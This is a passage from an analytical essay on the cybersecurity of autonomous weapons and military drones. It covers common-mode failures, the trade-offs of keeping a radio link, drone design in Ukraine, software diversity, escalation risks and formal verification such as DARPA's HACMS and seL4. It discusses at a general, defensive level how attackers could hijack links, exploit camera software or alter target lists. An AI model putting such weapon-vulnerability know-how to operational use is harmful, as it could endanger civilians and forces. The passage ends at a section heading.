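An autonomous weapon can operate without a radio link, which makes it harder for an attacker to reach in flight, but a successful attack can be far more damaging. If someone corrupts an autonomous drone before take-off, its crew may not notice or may be unable to stop it, and every drone with the same software may misbehave too.

Scharre makes the fullest case that autonomy adds danger. He compares autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, in which a person approves each target. The comparison is useful because both run on computers with flaws.

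### One fault in many weapons

In a common-mode failure, many units fail at once from one shared cause. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, where a tsunami knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators in 2011. Software can fail in the same way. When eight American F-22 fighters made their first deployment across the Pacific, their computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. All eight had the same flaw, which testing had missed. The pilots got back to Hawaii by following their refuelling tankers.

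An attacker who found a flaw in one weapon could deliberately cause a failure like this in every identical weapon. Scharre's worst case is "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

The harm depends on how much damage a faulty weapon could do before someone stops it, which Scharre calls its damage potential. His examples are weapons that hunt radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew already know or suspect is there. If its software mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, it could hit only a radar in its narrow view, and the crew could stop firing more missiles. The Harpy, a single-use drone, can search a wide area for over two and a half hours. With the same fault, it would have much longer to find a wrong target, and the crew might be unable to call it back. A reusable autonomous drone might stay in the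 air for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

The damage grows with the number of weapons affected. Suppose a fault makes 50 patrolling drones treat friendly vehicles as targets. Each drone carries four missiles and fires one immediately, then another every ten minutes. If commanders halt all the drones after 15 minutes, the drones will already have fired 100 missiles. If nobody can halt them, they will fire all 200 within half an hour. If a person had to approve each shot, someone would probably notice the first few mistakes and stop the rest.

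People make terrible mistakes in war too, but Scharre argues that thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. This protection is weaker when people all rely on the same computer system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In the first case, the system identified a British Tornado as a missile, and the crew accepted the identification and approved the shot. An Army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Nobody had hacked the Patriot, but an attacker who corrupted its identifications could have exploited the same trust.

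The Patriot crews at least limited the damage. After the first incident, they kept their batteries on standby. Nine days later, one crew brought a battery to readiness without realising or remembering that it would then fire automatically, and the battery shot down an American fighter. Scharre points out that people regained control quickly both times. A fully autonomous Patriot with the same faults could have shot down many more aircraft.

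### Noticing too late

Vignard argues that a flaw in an autonomous weapon may go unnoticed for longer because operators are further from the weapon, in both distance and time, and interact with it less. If they have no contact with it during its mission, they can't tell whether it is working properly.

Tampering can also be harder to notice when a weapon's normal behaviour is surprising. Vignard's example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves was so unexpected that experts called it "non-human", but it was a creative strategy rather than an error. Operators of a weapon that plans for itself might get used to odd choices that turn out well, and so have one less reason to suspect a problem if an attacker changed its route. This argument is weaker for simple weapons, such as a drone that should fly a fixed route, because an unexplained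 turn ought to worry anyone who sees it.

Long missions give an attacker more time to find and use a flaw. Vignard quotes a 2016 statement by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that software flaws lasted an estimated 10 months on average before someone discovered and patched them. A small drone could easily spend that long in storage, though not in flight, and some weapons might wait at sea for long periods.

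### Nobody on board to refuse

In April 1999, during the Kosovo war, the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at coordinates their operations centre had supplied for a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the weapon's camera cleared enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field.

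Scharre tells this story to show what a person can add. The crew were dealing with an apparent mistake, but they could also have rejected coordinates altered by a hacker. Singer similarly said in the talk that Vice covered that a person might question an order that made no sense, whereas a computer would follow it once an attacker had access. Designers can program a weapon to reject some absurd orders, such as an attack on its own base, but they have to anticipate them.

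A human supervisor is less useful if the attacker controls the supervisor's equipment. Scharre notes that today's automatic defensive weapons, which shoot down incoming missiles and rockets, sit on crewed ships, bases and vehicles. Their operators have a wired connection and can physically disable them. A remote supervisor has to send the stop command through software, so one attack could cause the wrong strikes and block the command to end them. An attacker might also show the supervisor false information, much as Stuxnet hid the changes to the centrifuges at Natanz. Requiring human approval for each target helps only if the attacker hasn't compromised the screen or the approval button.

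### Why autonomy might reduce the danger

Counter-drone equipment such as EnforceAir can't take over a drone that accepts no commands in flight, so an attacker has to get in another way, such as through the maintenance laptop or the camera.

Short flights also help because they give an intruder little time to break in by radio, but they do little against a file that someone corrupted while the drone was being stored or prepared.

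An exploit may also work only once. Vignard says that zero-day exploits are "worthless" once someone has announced, discovered or used them. This is too strong for weapons that take months to patch, but the first use does warn the owner. An attacker with one good exploit would be reluctant to use it on one drone but much more willing to use it on 1,000 identical drones at once, so this argument is less reassuring for large fleets.

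Most successful attacks would probably disable a weapon, since redirecting one takes far more knowledge of its software. A disabled drone is a military problem for its owner but much less dangerous to everyone else than a redirected one.

Autonomy may make weapons easier to redirect, though. An attacker with 100 stolen remotely piloted drones would need 100 working radio links and people to fly the drones. If the drones were autonomous, the attacker might only have to change one target list before the crews loaded it, because the drones' own software would do the flying and searching.

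*AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 report from the American military research organisation CNA, concludes that the commonly feared problems with autonomy pose little real risk of civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces. One reason is that armed forces use weapons within a larger process for deciding when to use force. An officer who knows where friendly troops are can keep a weapon away from them, even if its recognition software is poor. This is a good reply to worries about a random fault in one weapon, but it is less convincing if an attacker has compromised the planning system, because the same process would then pass false information to the weapon.

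### The connection dilemma

A communications link lets the crew watch a weapon, recall it, patch it or take control. The link could also let an attacker reach the weapon. An army could remove the link to prevent hacking, but Scharre calls this "a strange choice". Malicious software could still get in during maintenance, and the crew would have lost their means of regaining control.

A little algebra shows when Scharre is right. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker compromises a weapon with a link, and *q* the chance for the same weapon without one. Let *s* be the chance that the crew use the link to stop a compromised weapon in time. The chance of a compromise that nobody stops is *p* × (1 − *s*) with the link and *q* without it. Removing the link is therefore safer only if

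*q* < *p* × (1 − *s*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 2% and *q* is 1%, so removing the link halves the chance of a compromise. If the crew could stop 80% of compromised weapons, the linked weapon would be safer, because its chance of an unstopped compromise would be 0.4%, compared with 1% for the weapon without a link. If the crew could stop only 20%, the linked weapon's chance would be 1.6%, and the weapon without a link would be safer. The two weapons would be equally safe if the crew could stop half.

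Scharre's argument therefore depends on the crew being fairly good at stopping a hacked weapon. GAO's tests give some reason to doubt this, since intruders worked undetected for weeks and sometimes got around operators who did notice them. A crew also has little chance of diagnosing a problem in a drone that reaches its target in five minutes, but a much better chance with one that patrols all day. Removing the link might make sense for the short mission but would probably be a mistake for the long one.

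The calculation leaves out the link's value when nobody has hacked the weapon. With a link, a crew can cancel an attack if civilians arrive or the fighting stops.

Vignard raises the related problem of a flaw discovered after a weapon is already on a long mission. The owner would want to patch the weapon remotely, recall it or at least shut it down. Remote patching is the most useful option but also the riskiest, because the weapon must be able to accept new software while its owner has no physical access to it. An attacker could do much less with a command that can only end the mission.

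### What designers have chosen in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how designers handle this dilemma, although they are responding mainly to jamming. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* draws on interviews with 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. Early versions of the small attack drones that pilots fly through video goggles sent analogue video, which an enemy could watch by tuning a receiver to the right frequency. Makers have since moved towards digital links that hop between frequencies and are harder to intercept. They have also made the drones harder to jam by spreading the control signals over a wider range. In 2023 the drones mostly used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz, but by 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz.

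Many drones now replace the radio with a thin glass fibre, which unrolls behind the drone and carries the pilot's commands and the video. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says these fibre-optic drones can strike over 30 kilometres away, and that Russian ones helped make Ukraine's position in the Kursk region unsustainable before the Ukrainian withdrawal in March 2025. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones made up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026, up from about a fifth. Russia is also expanding their use, as NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reported in November.

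The cable largely solves the dilemma for short missions. It keeps the pilot in control and leaves no radio signal for a distant attacker to jam or imitate. But it limits the drone's range, doesn't protect the pilot's computer, and has become expensive. The Kyiv Independent reported that the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from about $300 to $2,500, while an entire radio-controlled drone could cost as little as $350. Both sides import most of their cable from China.

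Other designers have responded to jamming by adding autonomy. Trench Art, a publication about the war, reports that Ukrainian drones can now strike through Russian jamming thanks to the widespread use of AI for terminal guidance, in which software steers the last part of the flight. If a pilot has already chosen the target, the drone is not a fully autonomous weapon.

Russia's Geran attack drones can also navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). This makes them less dependent on satellite signals that Ukraine can disrupt. But an attacker who can no longer mislead the drone by radio might try to alter the stored pictures before launch.

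Some designers have added connections instead. Molloy describes a growing number of drones with SIM cards, which let operators control them or correct their aim through Ukraine's commercial mobile networks. This gets around some of the jamming but makes the drone dependent on a phone company's equipment.

Satellite internet creates a similar dependence. In October 2026, Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* reported that problems with Starlink, run by the American company SpaceX, were threatening Ukraine's progress against faster Russian drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes Russian forces looking for alternatives to Starlink to repeat the success of their January 2026 strikes on Ukrainian supply routes.

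Designers on both sides seem willing to give up a lot to keep a person connected to the drone, and they turn to autonomy where the connection fails. We can't infer from this how well they have protected their drones against hacking. Pilots notice at once when they lose the video, so designers quickly learn which drones the enemy can jam, but they may never learn that a drone missed because someone had altered a file.

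### Would different designs help?

An army could reduce common-mode failures by buying several kinds of drone with different software. Suppose it owns 1,000 autonomous drones, all of one design, and there is a 5% chance that the design has a flaw an enemy can exploit. Assume the enemy will find any such flaw and use it against every drone that has it. The army has a 5% chance of losing all 1,000 drones, so on average it loses 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 drones.

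Now suppose the army buys 100 drones of each of ten designs, and each design independently has a 5% chance of an exploitable flaw. The chance of losing all ten groups is 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion. But the chance that none of the designs has such a flaw is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the army has about a 40% chance of losing at least one group. The average loss is still 50 drones.

These designs are unlikely to be completely independent. Suppose they all use the same image library, which has a separate 2% chance of a flaw that would let the enemy compromise every drone. The chance of losing the whole fleet would then rise to about 2%. The table also shows the single design with this library added.

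| Invented fleet of 1,000 drones | Chance of losing all | Chance of losing at least 100 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One design | 5% | 5% | 50 |
| Ten independent designs | about 1 in 10 trillion | about 40% | 50 |
| One design, with the library | about 7% | about 7% | 69 |
| Ten designs sharing the library | about 2% | about 41% | 69 |

Using several drone designs makes an army less likely to lose a war because all its drones fail, but it can make a massacre more likely. If the enemy can only disable the drones, an army with 1,000 drones split evenly among ten designs will usually have at least 900 left, which is much better than risking all of them. If the enemy can redirect the drones against a town, 100 may be enough for a catastrophe, and using ten designs instead of one raises the chance of that from 5% to 40%.

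More designs also cost more to test. If the army spreads the same testing budget over ten designs and the chance of a flaw in each rises to 10%, the average loss doubles to 100 drones, and the chance of losing at least one group rises to about 65%. In *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) similarly found from simulations that diversity did not always make a computer network safer, because the result depended heavily on how vulnerable the different versions were.

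Different teams also tend to make the same mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities separately write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They tested 48 of the resulting programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions.

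Combining different programs still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues put them in every possible group of three and took the majority's answer. Average failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. A drone could use the same method by running three versions of its software. However, random tests are a poor guide to a deliberate attack, because an enemy would search for the rare input on which two versions fail together and then use it every time.

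AI makes extra versions of a program easier to write, but it may also make them more alike. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that if a few AI systems write most software, products from different companies may share the same weaknesses. It suggests that telling the systems to vary their work might be enough to prevent this. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for doubt. It compared solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve AI models. Letting five solutions vote raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the style of the prompt.

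Armies have practical reasons to prefer fewer designs. Vignard notes that common standards help weapons work together. More than 500 Ukrainian companies were making small attack drones by 2025, and Molloy reports that the industry is now moving from a "zoo of drones" towards standard, modular designs. This should make the drones easier to supply and repair, but one exploit could then work on many more of them. The earlier variety may have given less protection than it seemed, since different-looking drones can share a flight-control program or a chip.

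### What a hacked weapon could do in a crisis

Suppose two countries are close to war, and one country's armed drone sinks the other's patrol boat. The drone's owner blames hackers. This may be true, but a government that had ordered the attack would probably say the same, so the denial is weak evidence. The owner could hand over the drone's records, but the other country might suspect tampering. Opening the drone's software to inspection would be more convincing, but it would also show a rival how to attack the rest of the fleet.

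Scharre describes a similar problem in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve more missiles, so he reported a malfunction. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches. Soviet leaders had a hotline to Washington, but an American denial would have been of little use, because the Americans would also have denied a real attack.

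Reusable drones could make such incidents more likely. Launching a Harpy is a decision to attack, because it can't return. A reusable drone can patrol a disputed area before any fighting starts, and a government may prefer to risk a drone there than a crew. Scharre warns that this could leave the decision to start a war to the drone's software. A third country that wanted the two sides to fight might only need to make a drone fire once.

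The fighting could then escalate faster than people could respond. Vignard calls this a "flash conflict", after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices fell by nearly 10% within minutes and automated trading made the fall worse. A flash conflict could start by accident if two armies' automated systems kept reacting to each other, or a hacker could start one on purpose. The comparison has limits, because weapons take time to reach their targets and eventually run out of ammunition. But a war would also be harder to stop, because nobody has the power to halt both sides the way a stock exchange can suspend trading when prices fall too quickly.

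A secret exploit could add to the pressure to attack early. A government that knows how to disable its rival's drones may lose that ability when the rival next patches its software, so it has a reason to strike before then. If the rival suspects its drones are vulnerable, it has a reason to launch them while they still work.

Redirecting a single drone could put a whole fleet of the same type out of use. Vignard expects that if a hacked weapon attacked civilians or its own side, the army might ground every weapon of that type while it investigated whether the cause was a malfunction, human error or an enemy. A false claim of responsibility might have the same effect if the army couldn't rule it out. If a fleet of 1,000 drones were split evenly among ten separate designs, the army might have to ground only 100, unless investigators suspected a software library that all ten shared. During a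 war, though, commanders might decide they couldn't spare the drones and keep launching them before anyone knew whether they were safe.

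## Can weapon software be proved secure?

Engineers can prove that parts of a weapon's software are free of certain flaws. In the best-documented trial, an American research programme rebuilt much of the software on two uncrewed aircraft using such proofs, and testers who had easily hacked the originals couldn't take over the new versions. However, nobody knows how to prove that a weapon recognises its targets correctly, and until recently even the simpler proofs took years of expert work.

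### What a proof adds to testing

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that software meets a stated specification. Suppose the imagined drone's mission computer stores the characters of an incoming message in 100 places in its memory, numbered 0 to 99. The specification is that the program never writes outside those places. Proving this would rule out the kind of buffer overflow described earlier.

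Suppose a program rejects any message whose stated length is more than 100 characters and passes the rest to a copying routine. A tester tries messages of 0, 50, 100, 101 and 300 characters and finds no problem. But a typical length field can hold about 4.3 billion values, and the number of possible 100-character messages has 241 digits, so nobody can test every possible message.

A proof deals with whole groups of cases at once. If the stated length, *n*, is 0 or more than 100, the program writes nothing. If *n* is between 1 and 100, the routine writes to places 0 to *n* − 1, the last of which is at most 99.

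A proof checker would reject that proof, even though it looks complete, because many programs store lengths as numbers that can be negative. A stated length of −1 passes the check because it is less than 100, and some copying routines then treat it as 4,294,967,295. To finish the proof, the programmer has to make the program reject negative lengths, which removes a vulnerability that all five tests missed.

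The specification should also require the program to accept every valid message of up to 100 characters. Otherwise, a program that rejected every message would pass, because it would never write in the wrong place, but the crew could not command the drone. Even with this requirement, the proof covers only how the program handles a message, not whether the order in it is a good one.

### Two aircraft that were easy to hack

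DARPA set up its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to test whether such proofs could protect real vehicles. The final report of the programme's main aircraft project, Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), attributes the vehicles' vulnerability partly to their growing use of the same software as ordinary computers.

The project ran from August 2012 to April 2017. Researchers developed their tools on a modified commercial quadcopter with a Pixhawk flight-control board. Boeing's engineers then applied them to the company's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot.

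A red team easily broke into both aircraft before the redesign. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team compromised the quadcopter in several ways, such as by hijacking its unencrypted radio link. They got into the helicopter within an hour, through configuration problems and memory errors in third-party components. DARPA's *HACMS* says they easily reached the flight computer from there, although Boeing's engineers had been confident the helicopter was immune.

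Although the Little Bird was a test aircraft and not a weapon in service, this is unusually direct evidence that an attacker can use a flaw in purchased software to reach the controls of a military aircraft.

### How the redesign worked

The mission computer's original software was one large block, so an attacker who broke into any piece could reach the rest. The researchers divided it into partitions and used a small, verified program called seL4 to manage them.

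seL4 is a microkernel. A kernel, the core of an operating system, controls which programs can use which memory and devices. A microkernel does only the most basic of these jobs, so it is short enough for people to verify. Under seL4, a program can use a piece of memory or send a message to another program only if it holds a permission called a capability, which it can't forge. Researchers proved that the compiled kernel behaves as its specification requires, and that it therefore keeps programs apart except where the designers have allowed them to communicate.

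In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher describes a mission computer with two partitions. One held the critical code, including the code that communicated with the ground station and the flight computer. The other held the camera software, which ran on ordinary Linux. An attacker who took over Linux would control the camera but would not have permission to send orders to the flight computer.

The team then rewrote much of the critical code in Ivory, a programming language designed for the project. DARPA says the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. Ivory is memory-safe, so it rules out errors such as the overflow in the example. For example, it fixes the size of every list in advance and doesn't let programmers calculate memory addresses by hand. Memory safety is a much weaker guarantee than correctness, since a memory-safe program can still contain other errors,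 including ones that make a drone crash.

The researchers also had to show that the pieces were safe together. They built a formal model of each aircraft's architecture, listing its components and every connection between them. Each component had a contract stating what it assumed about its inputs and what it guaranteed about its outputs. A checking tool either proved that these contracts together met the requirements for the whole aircraft or produced an example in which they did not.

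One requirement was that the aircraft execute only unmodified commands from the ground station. To establish this, the team needed a correct encryption algorithm and assurance that every message had to pass through the decryption component before reaching the controls. A program traced the connections in the model to look for any path around that component. If an engineer later added such a path, the check would fail.

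The helicopter's standard radio protocol created a further problem by letting several ground stations share one aircraft. One station might have authority to point the camera but not to change the route. The team modelled the software that enforced these levels of authority and proved that it followed the rules.

Finally, the researchers generated the connecting code and settings for the real aircraft directly from the model, so that nobody could introduce a mismatch by hand. They did not verify most of the tool that generated them, but they did prove that the code passing messages between programs on seL4 was correct.

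Because of its particular hardware, the helicopter's flight computer kept VxWorks, which had no such proof. Cofer and colleagues call this "not optimal" but acceptable, since the verified mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. Even if this copy of VxWorks had flaws like those Armis later published, an attacker would have had to get past the mission computer to exploit them. This protects the flight computer only if there is no other way in, such as a technician's laptop plugged directly into it.

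Fisher calls this approach a "cyber-retrofit" and compares it to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. It is probably the programme's most useful idea for armies with many old weapons, because it lets them isolate bad software without replacing all of it.

### What the red team could still do

The red team returned after each of the programme's three 18-month phases. It had the source code and design documents, and its members attended design meetings. According to Fisher, it never again disrupted the operation of either redesigned aircraft.

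At first these tests focused on remote attacks. In one test, the testers had six weeks to break into the helicopter and failed. DARPA then gave them full administrator rights in the camera partition, where they could run their own programs, but they could not break out of that partition.

The team also staged attacks on the helicopter in flight. In one, they used a compromised device in a maintenance socket to try to spread malicious software from the data logger to other programs and disable the camera. In another, they used corrupted camera software to try to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace. The redesigned helicopter stopped both. However, these demonstrations are weaker evidence than the six weeks of open-ended testing, because the programme designed them itself and the forbidden airspace was simulated.

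Two test pilots were on board the helicopter during one attack, which DARPA emphasises as proof of its confidence in the software. The risk was smaller than this suggests, because a safety pilot on board could switch off the automation. It matters more to a buyer that the pilots noticed no difference in how the aircraft flew.

In its final report, the red team found the aircraft resilient against "most forms of attack", to a degree the team had rarely seen even in finished military systems. It found no memory corruption or partition escapes in the formally verified components it assessed.

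In August 2021, DARPA let hackers at the DEF CON convention in Las Vegas try to hack the quadcopter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes a video shown there of an attack on a conventional version. The attackers used an unpatched flaw in the camera software to replace the encryption keys for the radio link, then flew the drone to their own base. On the protected version, hackers could still break into the camera software, but none took over the drone. DARPA had disabled the drone's ability to fly, partly to comply with safety rules. A few days at a convention add little to the professional tests, since no one can tell how hard the best hackers tried.

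Most of what is public about HACMS comes from people who built, ran or funded it. The red team's failure is more convincing because the team had extensive access, but it is evidence only about the hackers of that time, and AI models can now do some of the same work in hours. The proofs don't weaken as attackers improve, provided their assumptions hold, but the unverified parts of the aircraft lack that protection.

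### What the proofs left out

Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give the aircraft any command, including one that destroys it, because they didn't want to decide in advance what a military operator might need to do. They write that if an attacker takes over such a user's identity, "no straightforward mitigation is possible".

Verifying the software does not stop many of the attacks that start with an email. An attacker who controls the crew's laptop could send the drone a valid order with a genuine signature, and the verified software would carry it out correctly. To protect against a stolen identity, the system has to limit what one user can order.

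The designers also couldn't prevent jamming, because anyone can transmit on a radio frequency. They required the aircraft to reject unauthorised commands and to follow a preset plan if it lost its link. For an autonomous weapon, that plan might be to continue the attack. A proof could show that the weapon follows the plan, but it couldn't show whether continuing the attack is wise.

Proofs also depend on assumptions about the hardware. The seL4 proofs assume that the processor meets its specification. The chip flaws Spectre and Meltdown showed that this assumption can be false, since they let a program learn the contents of memory that should have been private.

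An error in supporting software can do similar damage. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) describes a verified encryption library from the company Cryspen that gave wrong results because of a bug in a lower layer of its code. The article is strongly critical of Cryspen, but its main point is sound: users needed the whole library to work, not just the verified part. A week later, Bhargavan wrote on Cryspen's website that developers should state exactly what they have verified and what they assume (*The strengths and limits of formal verification*, 2026). A drone that relied on a library with this kind of fault to check its orders might reject genuine ones.

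Partial verification can also make software seem more secure than it is. Firefox had some verified components by 2021, but AI tools found hundreds of flaws in the browser in 2026.

### Why target recognition resists proof

The camera software on the HACMS quadcopter could detect objects of a chosen colour and draw boxes around them. The designers put it in the untrusted partition, which was sensible because the quadcopter didn't need it to fly safely.

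An autonomous weapon needs its recognition software to choose a target. Designers could isolate that software so that an attacker who compromised it couldn't rewrite the flight controls or the map boundary. But the critical code would have to accept some information from it, such as "tank at this position". A compromised recogniser could send a false position in a valid format.

Engineers could verify the ordinary code that decodes the picture and does the arithmetic. This would rule out many exploits, but it wouldn't show that the network labels the picture correctly. Proving that would require a mathematical specification of which arrangements of pixels show a tank. Nobody has one, which is why developers train networks on examples.

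Researchers can prove something narrower, which is that small changes to a particular picture won't change its label. The simple classifier described earlier gave each of 10,000 pixels a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and scored the lorry at −150, where anything above zero means "tank". If an attacker can change each pixel by at most *e* units of brightness, the score can change by at most

10,000 × 0.01 × *e* = 100*e*.

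With a limit of 1 unit, the score can't rise above −50, so no attack within that limit can make the software classify the lorry as a tank. With a limit of 2 units, the score can reach +50, as it does in the attack described earlier.

This guarantee applies to one picture and doesn't cover the next one, which the camera takes after the drone has moved. Mud, shadow or paint can easily change a pixel by dozens of units, so an enemy could use paint to exceed the guarantee's limit on pixel changes.

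Proofs about real networks are also much harder to produce. Many networks contain units that either pass on a number or output zero, depending on the picture. Just 100 such units have 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30, and a useful recognition network has far more units. Proof tools use approximations to avoid checking every combination, but as a result they often can't confirm that a picture is safe even when it is.

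It is more practical to prove that the ordinary code around the network keeps the drone inside its boundary, but the drone could still attack the wrong target within that boundary.

### Who can afford it?

The original verification of seL4 took 20 person-years. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that it required 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or about 23 lines of proof per line. The original software on the Little Bird's mission computer had 87,000 lines, ten times as many as seL4. At the same rate, a full proof would have taken 200 person-years.

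HACMS avoided most of the work of proving all its software fully correct. The researchers relied on full correctness proofs for small pieces such as seL4, used Ivory to get a guarantee that took less effort for much of the other code, and left the camera software unverified behind a partition.

Proofs also need maintenance, because a patch that changes a few lines of code can invalidate parts of a proof. An army that updates its drones every week would have to repair its proofs every week too. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* acknowledges that the methods can require a lot of expertise, that training takes time, and that the tools are less polished than ordinary ones. The agency is funding tools to help non-specialists and reduce the repair work.

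DARPA has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Its most prominent current project involves the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone that people fly remotely. According to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025), testing a typical software upgrade for an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months, and the agency hopes that proofs produced during development will shorten this. Faster testing may appeal to weapon programmes more than security does.

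The project began in June 2025 and should last about 24 months, so its main results are due around mid-2027. The Air Force chose the Reaper partly because it expected fewer technical and cultural obstacles than with other systems. Success would therefore be encouraging but might not carry over to a more difficult weapon.

The project may also be more modest than its publicity suggests. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With Improving, Strengthening DoD Cybersecurity* (2025) describes it as a retrofit of the Reaper. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* reports that the drone's chief engineer, Oren Edwards, said the tools would analyse past versions of its software to show that they find flaws better than conventional testing. The Reaper is the first of four planned demonstrations. MeriTalk, a government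 technology news site, reports that DARPA is offering to pay for red-team tests before and after each retrofit. If DARPA publishes the results, they should show more clearly how much the method helps on equipment in service.

The Air Force wants to replace the Reaper sooner than planned. It lost dozens of the drones in the war with Iran and now wants large numbers of a cheaper successor, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026).

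Verification might suit such a successor better than it suits the Reaper, because the cost of a proof depends on the design and not on the number of aircraft. If a proof cost $20 million, it would add $2 million to the price of each aircraft in a fleet of ten, but only $20,000 in a fleet of 1,000. A single shared flaw would also put more aircraft at risk in the larger fleet. However, developers under pressure to field the aircraft quickly may go ahead without waiting for the proof.

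### Proofs written by AI

AI is making proofs much easier to write. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models suit this work well because their mistakes do little harm. A small, reliable proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again.

Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with the company Theorem and started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests libraries by feeding them vast numbers of generated inputs.

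EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved each of 239 test programs would finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proof checker Rocq confirmed the results. The work took a few weeks.

The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology report. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

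The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years is impressive but not quite fair, because the seL4 proofs establish much more. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified". An image library that turned every picture upside down could still be proved never to crash. Claude did prove a stronger result for one component, the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib, showing that it matches a published standard.

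Anthropic's approach worked at this scale partly because no program should crash, so nobody had to specify what each library should do. A drone's navigation software would need such a specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that writing the right specification becomes the bottleneck as proofs become easier to produce. They work for a company that sells verification, so they stand to gain if experts are needed, but the difficulty of defining a tank suggests they are right.

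For weapons, the main benefit is that one proof could protect a component used in many products. The PX4 overflow was the type of error these proofs rule out. But if the imagined drone used one of the 123 libraries to decode pictures, Anthropic's proof would not automatically cover the drone's copy. The proof applies to programs compiled for RISC-V processors, whereas the Nvidia module in Russia's V2U drone has an Arm processor. It also assumes that the program does one thing at a time and uses the library in the same way as the test, and the drone's software might do neither.

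Developers are extending the method to more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most laptops and servers. Such proofs could eventually help protect ground stations and update servers. Like Anthropic, the team verified the compiled program instead of the source code, so the proof holds even if the compiler that produced the program has bugs.

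The company Runtime Verification chose a component even closer to a drone's camera, the Linux code that reads a video device's description of itself. Researchers had found a serious memory error there in 2008 and another in 2024, and attackers used the second to unlock phones. The company set out to rewrite the code in Rust, a memory-safe language, and then prove that the new version had no such errors. It used language models at every step.

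Small, widely used components like this are probably the best place to start. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor recommends choosing programs of under 200,000 lines and planning from the beginning for people to adopt the verified version. This planning is especially important for weapons, since a proof about this year's library doesn't apply to the ten-year-old copy inside a missile. A weapon programme might install the new version sooner if it accepted the proof in place of some of its own tests, but it would still have to test the library with the rest of the weapon.

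## What design limits would contain a compromised weapon?

An attacker might take over the imagined drone's mission computer in flight, perhaps through the camera software, which nobody has proved secure. The attacker could then switch off any limit that computer enforces, such as a rule against attacking outside the map boundary. To keep working, a limit has to be enforced by another device or by people who use another computer. Designers can also reduce what an attacker gains from each break-in, so that capturing one drone doesn't give an enemy control of the rest.

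### Orders and files the drone can check

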